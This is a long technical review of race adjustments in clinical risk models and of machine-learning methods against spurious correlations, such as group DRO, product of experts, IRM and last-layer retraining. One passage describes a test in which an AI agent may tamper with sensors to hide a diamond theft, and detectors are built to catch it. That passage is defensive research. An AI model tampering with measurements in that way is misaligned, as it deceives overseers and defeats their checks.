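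Removing race changed the direction of the typical error for Black patients but hardly changed its size, and it increased the typical error for everyone else. The change is easier to defend as a way to avoid the treatment delays that overestimates can cause than as a way to improve accuracy. Defenders of the race adjustment can reply that underestimates can also do harm, since doctors may reduce the dose of a drug or turn down a healthy kidney donor.

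The best evidence for using race comes from cases where records are less complete for one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used family history to help predict colorectal cancer over ten years in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of cancer than White participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more said they did not know. A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer in White participants but 0.98 times in Black participants, so it did not help predict cancer in Black participants.

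A formula that ignores race must give family history the same weight for everyone. It treats the absence of a recorded history as equally reassuring for all patients, even if some were never asked. Zink and colleagues compared such a formula with one that included race and let the weight of family history vary by race. The formula without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When race was included, the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could mean more screening for Black patients.

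Better data quality does not explain all of that rise. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer, a difference that Zink and colleagues attribute to several causes, including unequal access to care. The formula also became only slightly better at ranking Black participants by risk, with its AUC for them rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Zink and colleagues add that a race adjustment can do harm elsewhere, for example when the outcome the model learns to predict is biased.

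Measuring instruments can cause the same problem as incomplete records. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that pulse oximeters miss low blood oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A formula that ignores race would treat the same reading as equally reassuring for both. A more accurate oximeter would remove that reason for using race, just as more complete family histories would for cancer screening.

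## How can a model be trained to ignore a feature that has been named?

Developers can rarely just delete a feature that a model should not use. Photographs of cows usually include the ground, and a model has to read the word "not" to understand a sentence. Developers instead change the training data, the loss or the final layer of the network. All of these methods require someone to name the feature, and most also require a record of which training examples contain it.

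Researchers often compare the methods on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Some of the labels are wrong, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, so small differences between scores mean little.

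### Changing the data

Reweighting gives more influence to examples in which the correlation fails. Developers sort the examples into groups by label and feature, then weight each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. In the cow and camel example, 950 of every 1,000 photographs show the usual ground and 50 do not, so each of the 50 counts 19 times as much as each of the others. The ground then matches the animal in half of the weighted data. The ground's log-odds fall to zero and the shape's stay at 2.20, so the best predictor relies on the shape.

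Reweighting cannot help a group with no examples. It also does little if a network can fit every training example perfectly, because the loss on the rare examples is then close to zero even when multiplied by 19. On the MultiNLI inference dataset, where the named feature was the presence of negation words, reweighting lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that reweighting overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

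Counterfactual editing creates examples that the data lack. An editor can change a text just enough to change its label, for example by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one that names the same actors, so that the names appear with both labels. An editor can also change only the unwanted feature and keep the label, for example by replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review. Developers can add the edited examples to the training set, or penalise the model when its outputs differ for two versions with the same label.

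*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) lists simple substitutions, generative models and crowd workers as sources of such edits. Swapping male and female names is easy, but automatically changing the sentiment of a whole document is hard. The paper also cites a study by Huang, Liu and Bowman in which models trained on edited SNLI examples generalised no better than models trained on unedited ones. Analysis by Gardner and colleagues suggests one reason for such failures: edits that always change the label can reverse a word's association with the label instead of removing it.

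### Training alongside a biased model

Developers can sometimes build a model of the shortcut without sorting the data into groups. For natural language inference, this can be a classifier that sees only the hypothesis. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used such a bias-only model to train a better one. They multiplied the two models' probabilities, a combination known as a product of experts:

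p̂_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j,

where p_k is the main model's probability for label k and b_k the bias-only model's. Training minimises −log p̂_y, where y is the true label, by adjusting the main model. Afterwards, developers discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the main model's raw score for the true label has size 1 − p̂_y. Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. The combined probabilities then equal the bias-only model's, so the gradient has size 0.1 on an example where the bias-only model gives the true label 0.9, and size 0.9 on one where it gives the true label 0.1. Ordinary training would give both examples a gradient of size 0.5, whereas the product makes the example that contradicts the shortcut nine times as influential as the other.

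In the cow and camel example, a ground-only model gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal that usually stands on that ground. At the start of training, 950 photographs each push the main model towards using the ground with a strength of 0.05, and 50 each push it away with a strength of 0.95. Both totals are 47.5, so they cancel. The photographs in which the network reads the shape correctly push the main model towards using the shape with a total strength of 85.5, and the others push it away with a total of 9.5. The main model therefore learns to use the shape but gets no net push towards using the ground. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the ground-only model would soon give the correct animal a probability near 1 in every photograph, and the main model would learn almost nothing.

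The cancellation also assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut is independent of the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding two tokens to each MultiNLI hypothesis. The token at the start usually revealed the label, and the token at the end indicated whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. Used alone, the main model was then biased against the label the first token suggested, giving it an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model.

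To fix this, Clark and colleagues replaced b_k with b_k raised to a learned power g(x), so that the network could adjust how much the bias-only model counts on each input. This brought the probability to 34.5%. But training can also push g(x) close to zero on every input, and the main model then learns the shortcut. That happened on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test with a misleading sentence added to each passage, where g averaged 0.13. An extra penalty raised the average to 5.16. They had no suitable validation data for setting the strength of this penalty, so they chose it using the test set, which probably makes the results with the penalty too favourable.

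A simpler approach is to weight each example by 1 − b_y, where b_y is the probability the bias-only model gives the true label, so that examples it gets right count less. This fails when the shortcut only rules out one of three labels, because b_y is then about 50% on almost every example and the weights are nearly equal.

The table shows results on tests where the shortcut fails. The shortcut is word overlap in HANS, clues in the hypothesis in the hard part of SNLI, and similar wording in Adversarial SQuAD. In FEVER, a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and the symmetric test includes each claim with every label. InferSent is an older and weaker model than BERT. The HANS and SQuAD rows come from Clark and colleagues, and the others come from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

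| Test | Method | Score on ordinary test | Score where shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, BERT | Product | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| HANS, BERT | Weighting by 1 − b_y | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 |
| SNLI hard part, BERT | Product | 90.5 → 90.1 | 80.5 → 82.2 |
| SNLI hard part, InferSent | Product | 84.2 → 80.4 | 68.9 → 73.7 |
| FEVER symmetric, BERT | Product | 86.0 → 86.5 | 56.5 → 66.3 |
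| Adversarial SQuAD | Product with learned power and penalty | 80.6 → 75.9 | 42.5 → 51.8 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers. All the methods raised scores where the shortcut fails, but most of the debiased models still scored well below their results on ordinary test data. Removing one shortcut did not remove another. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained a model against hypothesis clues only, it scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below the 61.9% of an ordinary model. A model trained with bias-only models for both shortcuts scored 68.0%.

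### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the goal of training from the lowest average loss to the lowest loss in the worst group. It needs a group label for every training example. With n_g examples in group g, Sagawa and colleagues minimise

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i).

The next table compares the best combined predictor for cows and camels with one that uses only shape. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor assigns to the true animal.

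| | Usual ground | Unusual ground | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and shape | 0.04 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| Shape only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it selects the combined predictor, whose average loss is 0.12, over the shape alone, at 0.33. Group DRO selects the shape alone because its loss in the worst group is 0.33, compared with 1.54 for the combined predictor. No other use of the two clues would do better in the worst group. If all four groups were the same size, the ground would carry no information, so no predictor could have an average loss below 0.33, and the worst group's loss is always at least the average.

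The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. When it draws an example from group g with loss ℓ, it makes two updates:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q ℓ), after which it rescales the weights to add up to 1,

θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ,

where η_q and η_θ set the size of the steps. Suppose the weights start at 0.25, η_q is 1 and the model is the combined predictor. After one update for each group, using its average loss, the two groups with unusual ground would each have a weight of 0.41 and the other two 0.09. The next steps would then mostly reduce the loss on cows on sand and camels on grass.

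Reweighting sets each group's weight before training, while group DRO raises the weights of groups with high loss during training. If the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is a global minimum, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where group DRO reaches a worst-group loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

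Like reweighting, group DRO can fail when a network fits the training data perfectly, because the worst group's training loss is then close to zero. With standard settings on the CelebA portraits, ordinary training and group DRO both reached over 99% accuracy on every group in the training set but only 41.1% on the worst group in the test set. A much stronger L2 (ridge) penalty raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy to 86.7%, and stopping training early also helped.

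The strong penalty did not help without the group objective. In ordinary training on Waterbirds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every example, so minimising the average loss led it to misclassify more of the rarest ones.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy after tuning. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it measures how well a model does while the correlation still holds.

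| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% / 97.0% | 47.8% / 94.9% | 66.4% / 82.8% |
| Reweighting | 88.0% / 95.1% | 83.3% / 92.9% | 64.8% / 81.2% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 77.7% / 81.4% |

### Penalising dependence on the feature

Veitch and colleagues call a model f counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

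where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z. Pairs of edited examples can test this directly. When there are none, developers can penalise the model for breaking a statistical condition that every invariant model meets. They need to know the value of Z for each example, and whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

In a photograph, the animal causes the pixels, so f(X) should be independent of Z among examples with the same label. The shape rule meets this condition because it labels 90% of cows and 10% of camels as "cow" on both grass and sand. But it labels 86% of all photographs with grass and 14% of those with sand as "cow", since most of the animals on grass are cows. Requiring equal shares across all photographs would therefore penalize the rule the developer wants.

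The input causes the label when a model reads product reviews to predict whether shoppers will mark them as helpful. Suppose books receive both more positive reviews and more "helpful" votes. Sentiment then predicts the votes even if it doesn't cause them. An invariant model uses only the parts of a review that sentiment does not affect, so its outputs should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews, whatever the votes. For a feature with two values, the penalties are

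- label causes input: Σ_y MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=y)),
- input causes label: MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1)).

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are the same. The lower formula assumes that a common cause links the feature and the label. If the link instead comes from how people selected the data, the upper formula can apply even when the input causes the label.

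Choosing the wrong penalty can do harm. In one experiment, the label was whether a reviewed product belonged in the "Clothing" category, which affects what people write. The penalty for the opposite causal direction made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. On MultiNLI, where writers composed each hypothesis to fit a label, the correct penalty improved worst-group accuracy but slightly lowered average accuracy, while the wrong penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the correct penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, which satisfies the condition but is useless. Even a useful model can meet the condition without being invariant on every input, because changes in individual answers can cancel out.

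The two conditions are also relevant to the dispute over whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity. If Z is race or sex, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness. Veitch and colleagues show that it implies demographic parity in some causal structures and equalised odds (equal error rates across groups) in others.

Standard penalties on the size of a model's weights do not distinguish shortcuts from wanted features, so they can suppress wanted features too. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) mostly studies linear models that use known causes of the outcome along with other features, some wanted and some shortcuts. The L1 and L2 penalties apply only to those other features. Suppose a wanted feature and a shortcut always have the same value in training, and their weights should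 add up to 1. L1 penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 however that total is split between the two features, so the shortcut may receive all the weight. L2 penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is lowest when each feature gets half.

In experiments on artificial data, the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with the known causes. When it also correlated with other wanted features, L1 and L2 increased the model's reliance on the shortcut. Hong and colleagues also claim to prove that L2 never increases a shortcut's weight, but this conflicts with their own experiment and with Bombari and Mondelli's finding that plain regression with enough data ignores a spurious feature, while an L2 penalty can make the model rely on it.

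A penalty based on each feature's estimated causal effect did better, but Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1, which effectively specified which feature to ignore. On a version of MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce the model's use of the shortcut also made its predictions worse. Hong and colleagues did not test the invariance penalties of Veitch and colleagues, which target a named feature.

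### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that ordinary training often produces good core features but gives the shortcut too much weight in this sum. They found that the worst-group accuracy of a network trained on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% on the original test images to 93.7% when the test birds were shown on a plain grey background. For a network whose training data contained no birds on the "wrong" background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

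Their method has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the others fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.

Only the small set needs group labels. The third step is logistic regression, which takes minutes even for large networks. An L1 penalty helps the new layer drop irrelevant features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%, below group DRO's 77.7%.

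Retraining only the last layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers have not learned. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and trained networks to classify the bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same class of picture in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit. The researchers could still recover the bottom half's class from the earlier layers when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck. Retraining the last layer also did little to change a preference for texture. Using training images without their original texture, it raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network raised it to 81.4%.

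Hill and colleagues later investigated why retraining can help even when the new data are also unbalanced. They found that the benefit came mainly from the retraining data being better balanced between groups than the original training set, and that retraining gave no improvement when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that retraining helps because the network represents familiar and unfamiliar examples differently.

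In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally improved models more than last-layer retraining, though it took longer. The study attributes group DRO's advantage to changing every layer and using all the training data. RR-ClArC and CFKD, which use explanations of a model's decisions to correct it, produced larger gains than either method.

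Almost all these methods, including some that train without group labels, use a validation set with group labels to choose their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that developers who have such labels should also train on them.

### When is the lost accuracy worth it?

Training a model to ignore a feature usually makes it less accurate on data where the feature still predicts the label. On SNLI, the product method lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.4 points and InferSent's by 3.9. BERT lost less, perhaps because it is the stronger model and can replace more of the shortcut with real inference.

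For cows and camels, using only the shape costs 5 points of accuracy while the usual correlation holds and gains 40 points if ground and animal become unrelated. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and all mistakes are equally bad. If c is the chance that the correlation disappears, ignoring the ground is worthwhile when

40c > 5(1 − c),

or when c is more than one in nine. A smaller chance is enough if mistakes about cows on sand are especially harmful. Someone who objects to a feature because it is unfair to use it may accept the loss even if the correlation is certain to hold.

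Veitch and colleagues also worked out when the best invariant model has the lowest possible worst-case loss, if the link between the feature and the label can change but the causal relationships cannot. Their main condition is that the parts of the input affected by the feature add no information about the label once the feature and the rest of the input are known. Product reviews can violate this condition. Enthusiastic reviewers may write in more detail, and shoppers may find the detail helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore any detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if that detail makes reviews more helpful for every kind of product.

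## What can be done about features that nobody has named?

When nobody has named the unwanted feature, a developer needs another way to identify it. Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data cannot reveal which feature is stable, so any such method rests on an assumption. Researchers have mostly assumed one of four things: that networks learn shortcuts first, that shortcuts vary between the places the data come from, that new unlabelled data include cases where the shortcut fails, or that a person or a language model will recognise a shortcut on seeing it.

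### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples it gets wrong, which form the error set E. They then train a second model to minimise

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

so each of the first model's mistakes counts λ times.

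In the cow and camel example, suppose the first model looks only at the ground. It misclassifies the 50 of 1,000 photographs with unusual ground, and λ = 19 then balances the data exactly as reweighting with group labels would. If the first model instead looks only at the shape, it misclassifies the 100 photographs in which it misreads the shape, and these then count as much as 1,900. In the weighted data, the shape gives the right answer only 32% of the time and the ground still does 95% of the time, so the second model will rely on the ground and treat a cow's shape as weak evidence of a camel. The method works only if the first model has learned the shortcut and not the core feature. EIIL makes a similar assumption, and it failed in Lin and colleagues' test when colour was the stable feature.

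Liu and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity. Across the four datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. They chose λ and the number of steps by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and found those labels essential, so someone still has to name the feature, though they need to label far fewer examples.

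The first model also has to make enough mistakes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) left the method out of its tests on CivilComments because the language model BERT had an error rate of only about 3%. Liu and colleagues had reported gains on the same dataset, so the result probably depends on when the first model stops training.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning From Others' Mistakes*, limited the first model's size instead of its training time. They fine-tuned TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, on MultiNLI, then used it as the bias-only model in a product of experts. They also sorted 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted "entailment" for two sentences with many words in common.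 The researchers had not specified either shortcut when training TinyBERT, but they were looking for these two when they sorted its errors, so it may have learned others that the count does not show.

The product raised BERT's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the half of the HANS test where overlapping words do not mean entailment, but lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on the other half. The overall HANS score of 68.8% is close to the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues reached with a bias-only model built to detect word overlap. Accuracy did not improve on the hard part of MultiNLI, where clues in the hypothesis fail. It went from 77.0% to 76.5% there, and fell from 84.5% to 81.4% on the ordinary MultiNLI test.

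Sanh and colleagues also added to each hypothesis a marker that usually indicated the correct label. When the marker was right at least 60% of the time, the product protected BERT from relying on it better than ordinary training did. This protection disappeared as the marker approached 100% reliability, because there were too few examples where the marker was wrong for the small model to make mistakes on.

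### Rules that are optimal in every environment

Researchers routinely shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets. The makers of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, did this with digits from different writers, which made the two sets similar but discarded the evidence of what stays the same from one writer to the next. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes keeping data from different sources, or "environments", separate and using the differences between them.

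Let Φ turn an input into features, let w be a classifier that uses those features, and let R_e be the average loss in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the Φ and w that

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

The condition requires one classifier to be the best possible in every training environment. Suppose cows and camels stand on their usual ground in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from another. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape can be optimal in both countries, but one that uses the ground in the ordinary way cannot, because the correct log-odds from the ground are 1.39 in the first country and 2.20 in the second.

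Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Φ is now the whole predictor and w a single number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down slightly would reduce the loss in some environment, the predictor is not optimal there and the penalty is positive.

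Arjovsky and colleagues' main example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y = X₁ + noise, and an effect X₂ = Y + noise. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the noise in X₂ has a variance of 1 in both. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. A regression on both features gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and is much more accurate in both. But if someone set X₂ to a million, the second regression's predictions would be wrong by about 900,000. Minimising the error in the worst environment would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors, and in this example a regression that minimises any such average relies mostly on X₂.

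IRM can fail when there are too few environments. Suppose the colour of the sky is another clue, right in 90% of photographs from the first country and 80% from the second, while the ground is right in 80% and 90%. If the two clues are independent for a given animal, then in both countries both clues are right in 72% of photographs, only one is right in 26%, and neither is right in 2%. A classifier can therefore count how many clues suggest a cow, without recording which ones, and the count will have the same relation to the label in both countries. IRM will select a classifier that combines this count with the shape, because it has a lower loss than one that uses the shape alone. In a third country, where ground and sky are unrelated to the animal, that classifier will make the mistakes IRM was meant to prevent.

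Adding environments in which the clues vary differently would expose the problem. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues show that each environment adds only one condition, so many predictors can satisfy all the conditions when features outnumber environments. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the main guarantee for IRM covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. More environments would not expose a shortcut that is equally reliable in all of them, as the chest tubes in X-rays could be.

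### Training several rules to disagree

ACE is one of several methods that train rules to agree on the labelled data and disagree on unlabelled examples from the new setting. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced another, DivDis.

The methods make different assumptions about how often the rules should disagree. DivDis pushes the rules' answers on the unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence. If each rule labels half the photographs "cow", independent rules disagree on half of them. D-BAT, a similar method, pushes the rules to disagree on every photograph. If only 10% of the unlabelled photographs show an animal on unusual ground, the shape rule and the ground rule disagree on only those 10%. Both methods then penalise this pair of rules, even though it is the pair they are supposed to find.

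Daniels and colleagues designed ACE to assume only a lower limit on the rate of disagreement. With two classifiers, it works as follows:

1. Train both classifiers on the labelled examples.
2. For each unlabelled photograph, multiply the first classifier's probability of "cow" by the second's probability of "camel", and do the same with the animals swapped.
3. Select the photographs with the highest products, up to the assumed minimum rate.
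4. Train each classifier towards its side of the disagreement on those photographs, then repeat.

In a batch of 64 unlabelled photographs with an assumed minimum disagreement rate of 50%, ACE selects 16 photographs for each direction of disagreement. If the first classifier gives a cow on sand a 60% chance of being a cow and the second gives it 45%, the first's probability of "cow" times the second's probability of "not cow" is 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. For a cow on grass that both classifiers are 95% sure about, the product is about 0.05. ACE therefore amplifies small disagreements and lets the classifiers agree about cows on grass. The assumed minimum starts at zero and rises during training. As long as it doesn't exceed the true rate, the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible loss on the unlabelled data.

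On their six datasets with complete correlations, Daniels and colleagues varied the true rate of disagreement from 10% to 100%. ACE with an assumed minimum of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, and ACE with an assumed minimum of 50% did best when the true rate was 50% or higher. They used the test labels to match each classifier to a feature, so the scores measure how good the candidate rules were, not how well a developer would choose between them.

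The standard Waterbirds data include some birds on the "wrong" background. On these data, worst-group accuracy was 51.1% for ordinary training, 67.7% for DivDis and 70.9% for ACE with a minimum of 50%, but only 53.9% for ACE with a minimum of 10%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, had reached 91.4%. Methods that rely on disagreement therefore make the most sense when the training data contain no exceptions to learn from.

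A developer can try to estimate the minimum by raising it until the validation loss rises sharply. The signal was strong on artificial datasets and moderate on realistic ones, but Daniels and colleagues used the true rates and test results to decide what counted as a sharp rise.

The language-model application was detecting measurement tampering. Suppose an AI agent has to protect a diamond, and several sensors report whether the diamond is still there. A language model learns from trusted cases, in which the sensors are always right. In other cases, the agent may have tampered with the sensors to hide a theft. The developer wants a classifier that detects whether the diamond is safe, but one that detects whether the sensors report that it is safe would fit the trusted cases equally well.

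Here the rules can disagree in only one direction, because the agent has no reason to tamper when the diamond is safe. The desired classifier is therefore the one that answers "no" when they disagree, and identifying it requires no extra labels. About 10% of the untrusted cases were false reports of success. On the diamond task, ACE's AUC was within 1 point of the best method's. On a task with generated stories, it did much better than two simple baselines but worse than the best method, which scored 0.961. That method looks for contradictions between the sensors, which ACE does not use, so ACE may be more useful against an agent that tampers with every sensor consistently. The language models had 350 million and 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current ones.

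Two rules can disagree without either being the intended one. Two classifiers could both classify the labelled photographs by the ground, then disagree about new ones because of something irrelevant, such as the lighting. Daniels and colleagues name this as one of the method's two fundamental limits. The other is its sensitivity to the assumed minimum.

### Finding shortcuts and testing for them

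Developers can also search a dataset or a trained model for possible shortcuts, then let a person decide which ones matter. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spuriosity Rankings*. They used a network trained to resist adversarial examples because people can more easily recognise the patterns that activate its internal features. For each class, they selected the five features that contributed most to the network's answer. People then looked at the images that most strongly activated each feature and judged whether it detected the object or something else.

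They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, and these pairs covered 357 classes. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. For example, a feature that detects flowers is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

Wang and colleagues then ranked the images in each class by how strongly they activated its spurious features. Otters in water ranked near the top of their class and otters on land near the bottom. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on low-ranked images overall, and the gap in accuracy between high- and low-ranked images tended to be large for the same classes. They concluded that the training data influence these biases far more than the training method does. Retraining a model's last layer on low-ranked images reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy. Using the same approach on CelebA, where researchers had concentrated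 on gender, they found signs that a hair-colour classifier might also associate brown skin with brown hair.

A gap in accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the feature, since photographs of otters on land may be harder to classify for other reasons. In some classes the gap was reversed, often because the spurious feature was more strongly associated with another class. A more direct test is to change the feature while keeping the rest of the input fixed.

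Ravuru and Srivastava automated such a test for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model, GPT-4o, rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a third checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, it was using the pattern.

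On MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including the known ones involving negation and word overlap. The rewriting test confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither model used the pattern in which a premise with "always" or "every" is followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "no", even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. A strong correlation in the training data therefore doesn't show that a model relies on it.

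The patterns can also supply the group labels that other methods need. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer with these labels raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. The published result with human-labelled groups is 70.1%. The search found six of the eight demographic categories in the human labels but missed "male" and "female".

It can find only patterns that a language model proposes and that code can express, which excludes most differences of topic or style. The rewriting is also imperfect. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 rewritten examples and found that 94 still had the right label, and removing a word can change other things too. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) needs no description of the pattern. It looks for directions in a network's internal representation that lead the network to give the same answer to examples of different classes, then retrains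 the last layer so that these directions no longer help it predict the label. This can capture subtle patterns of pixels, but a person needs to know what a direction represents to judge whether the model should ignore it.

### How far can comparisons of these methods be trusted?

The method that does best in one comparison often does poorly in another. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests with BERT, a weighted product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, while retraining the last layer did not help. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer did best, at 71.8%, and the weighted product reached only 64.7%.

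Methods for generalising to new environments have settings that are hard to choose. Choosing them with validation data from the training environments can favour models that use the shortcut, and many of these methods are supposed to work without labelled data from the new environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. The paper introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways to choose settings. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on all seven datasets.

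This suggests that some earlier gains came from weak baselines or more extensive tuning. The specialised methods may still help against a strong shortcut, because new environments can differ in many ways that do not involve one. On Waterbirds and CelebA, which researchers chose for their spurious correlations, ordinary training still does badly on the worst group.

The benchmarks themselves also disagree. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds, a version of last-layer retraining, was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Scores on the two were negatively correlated. The researchers proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark:

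- Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group scores.
- The benchmark should agree most with others in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

They measure that difficulty by

K = log [ P(labels of worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of worst group | ordinary model) ],

which is high if reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. In the cow and camel example, the average loss on unusual ground was 1.54 for the combined predictor and 0.33 for the shape alone, so K would be 1.21 per photograph. K depends on the model as well as the data, because a network that sees only black-and-white pictures cannot use a colour shortcut however strong the correlation is.

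The table gives some of their results. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and a higher agreement number means the benchmark agrees more with others whose K is similar. ImageNetBG tests whether image models depend on backgrounds, and CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
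| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Bell and colleagues concluded that ImageNetBG fails all three criteria and MultiNLI fails the last. The conclusion about MultiNLI is less certain, because MultiNLI could disagree with the image benchmarks for reasons unrelated to its validity. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that K values from BERT and from image networks are not comparable, and CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in their study.

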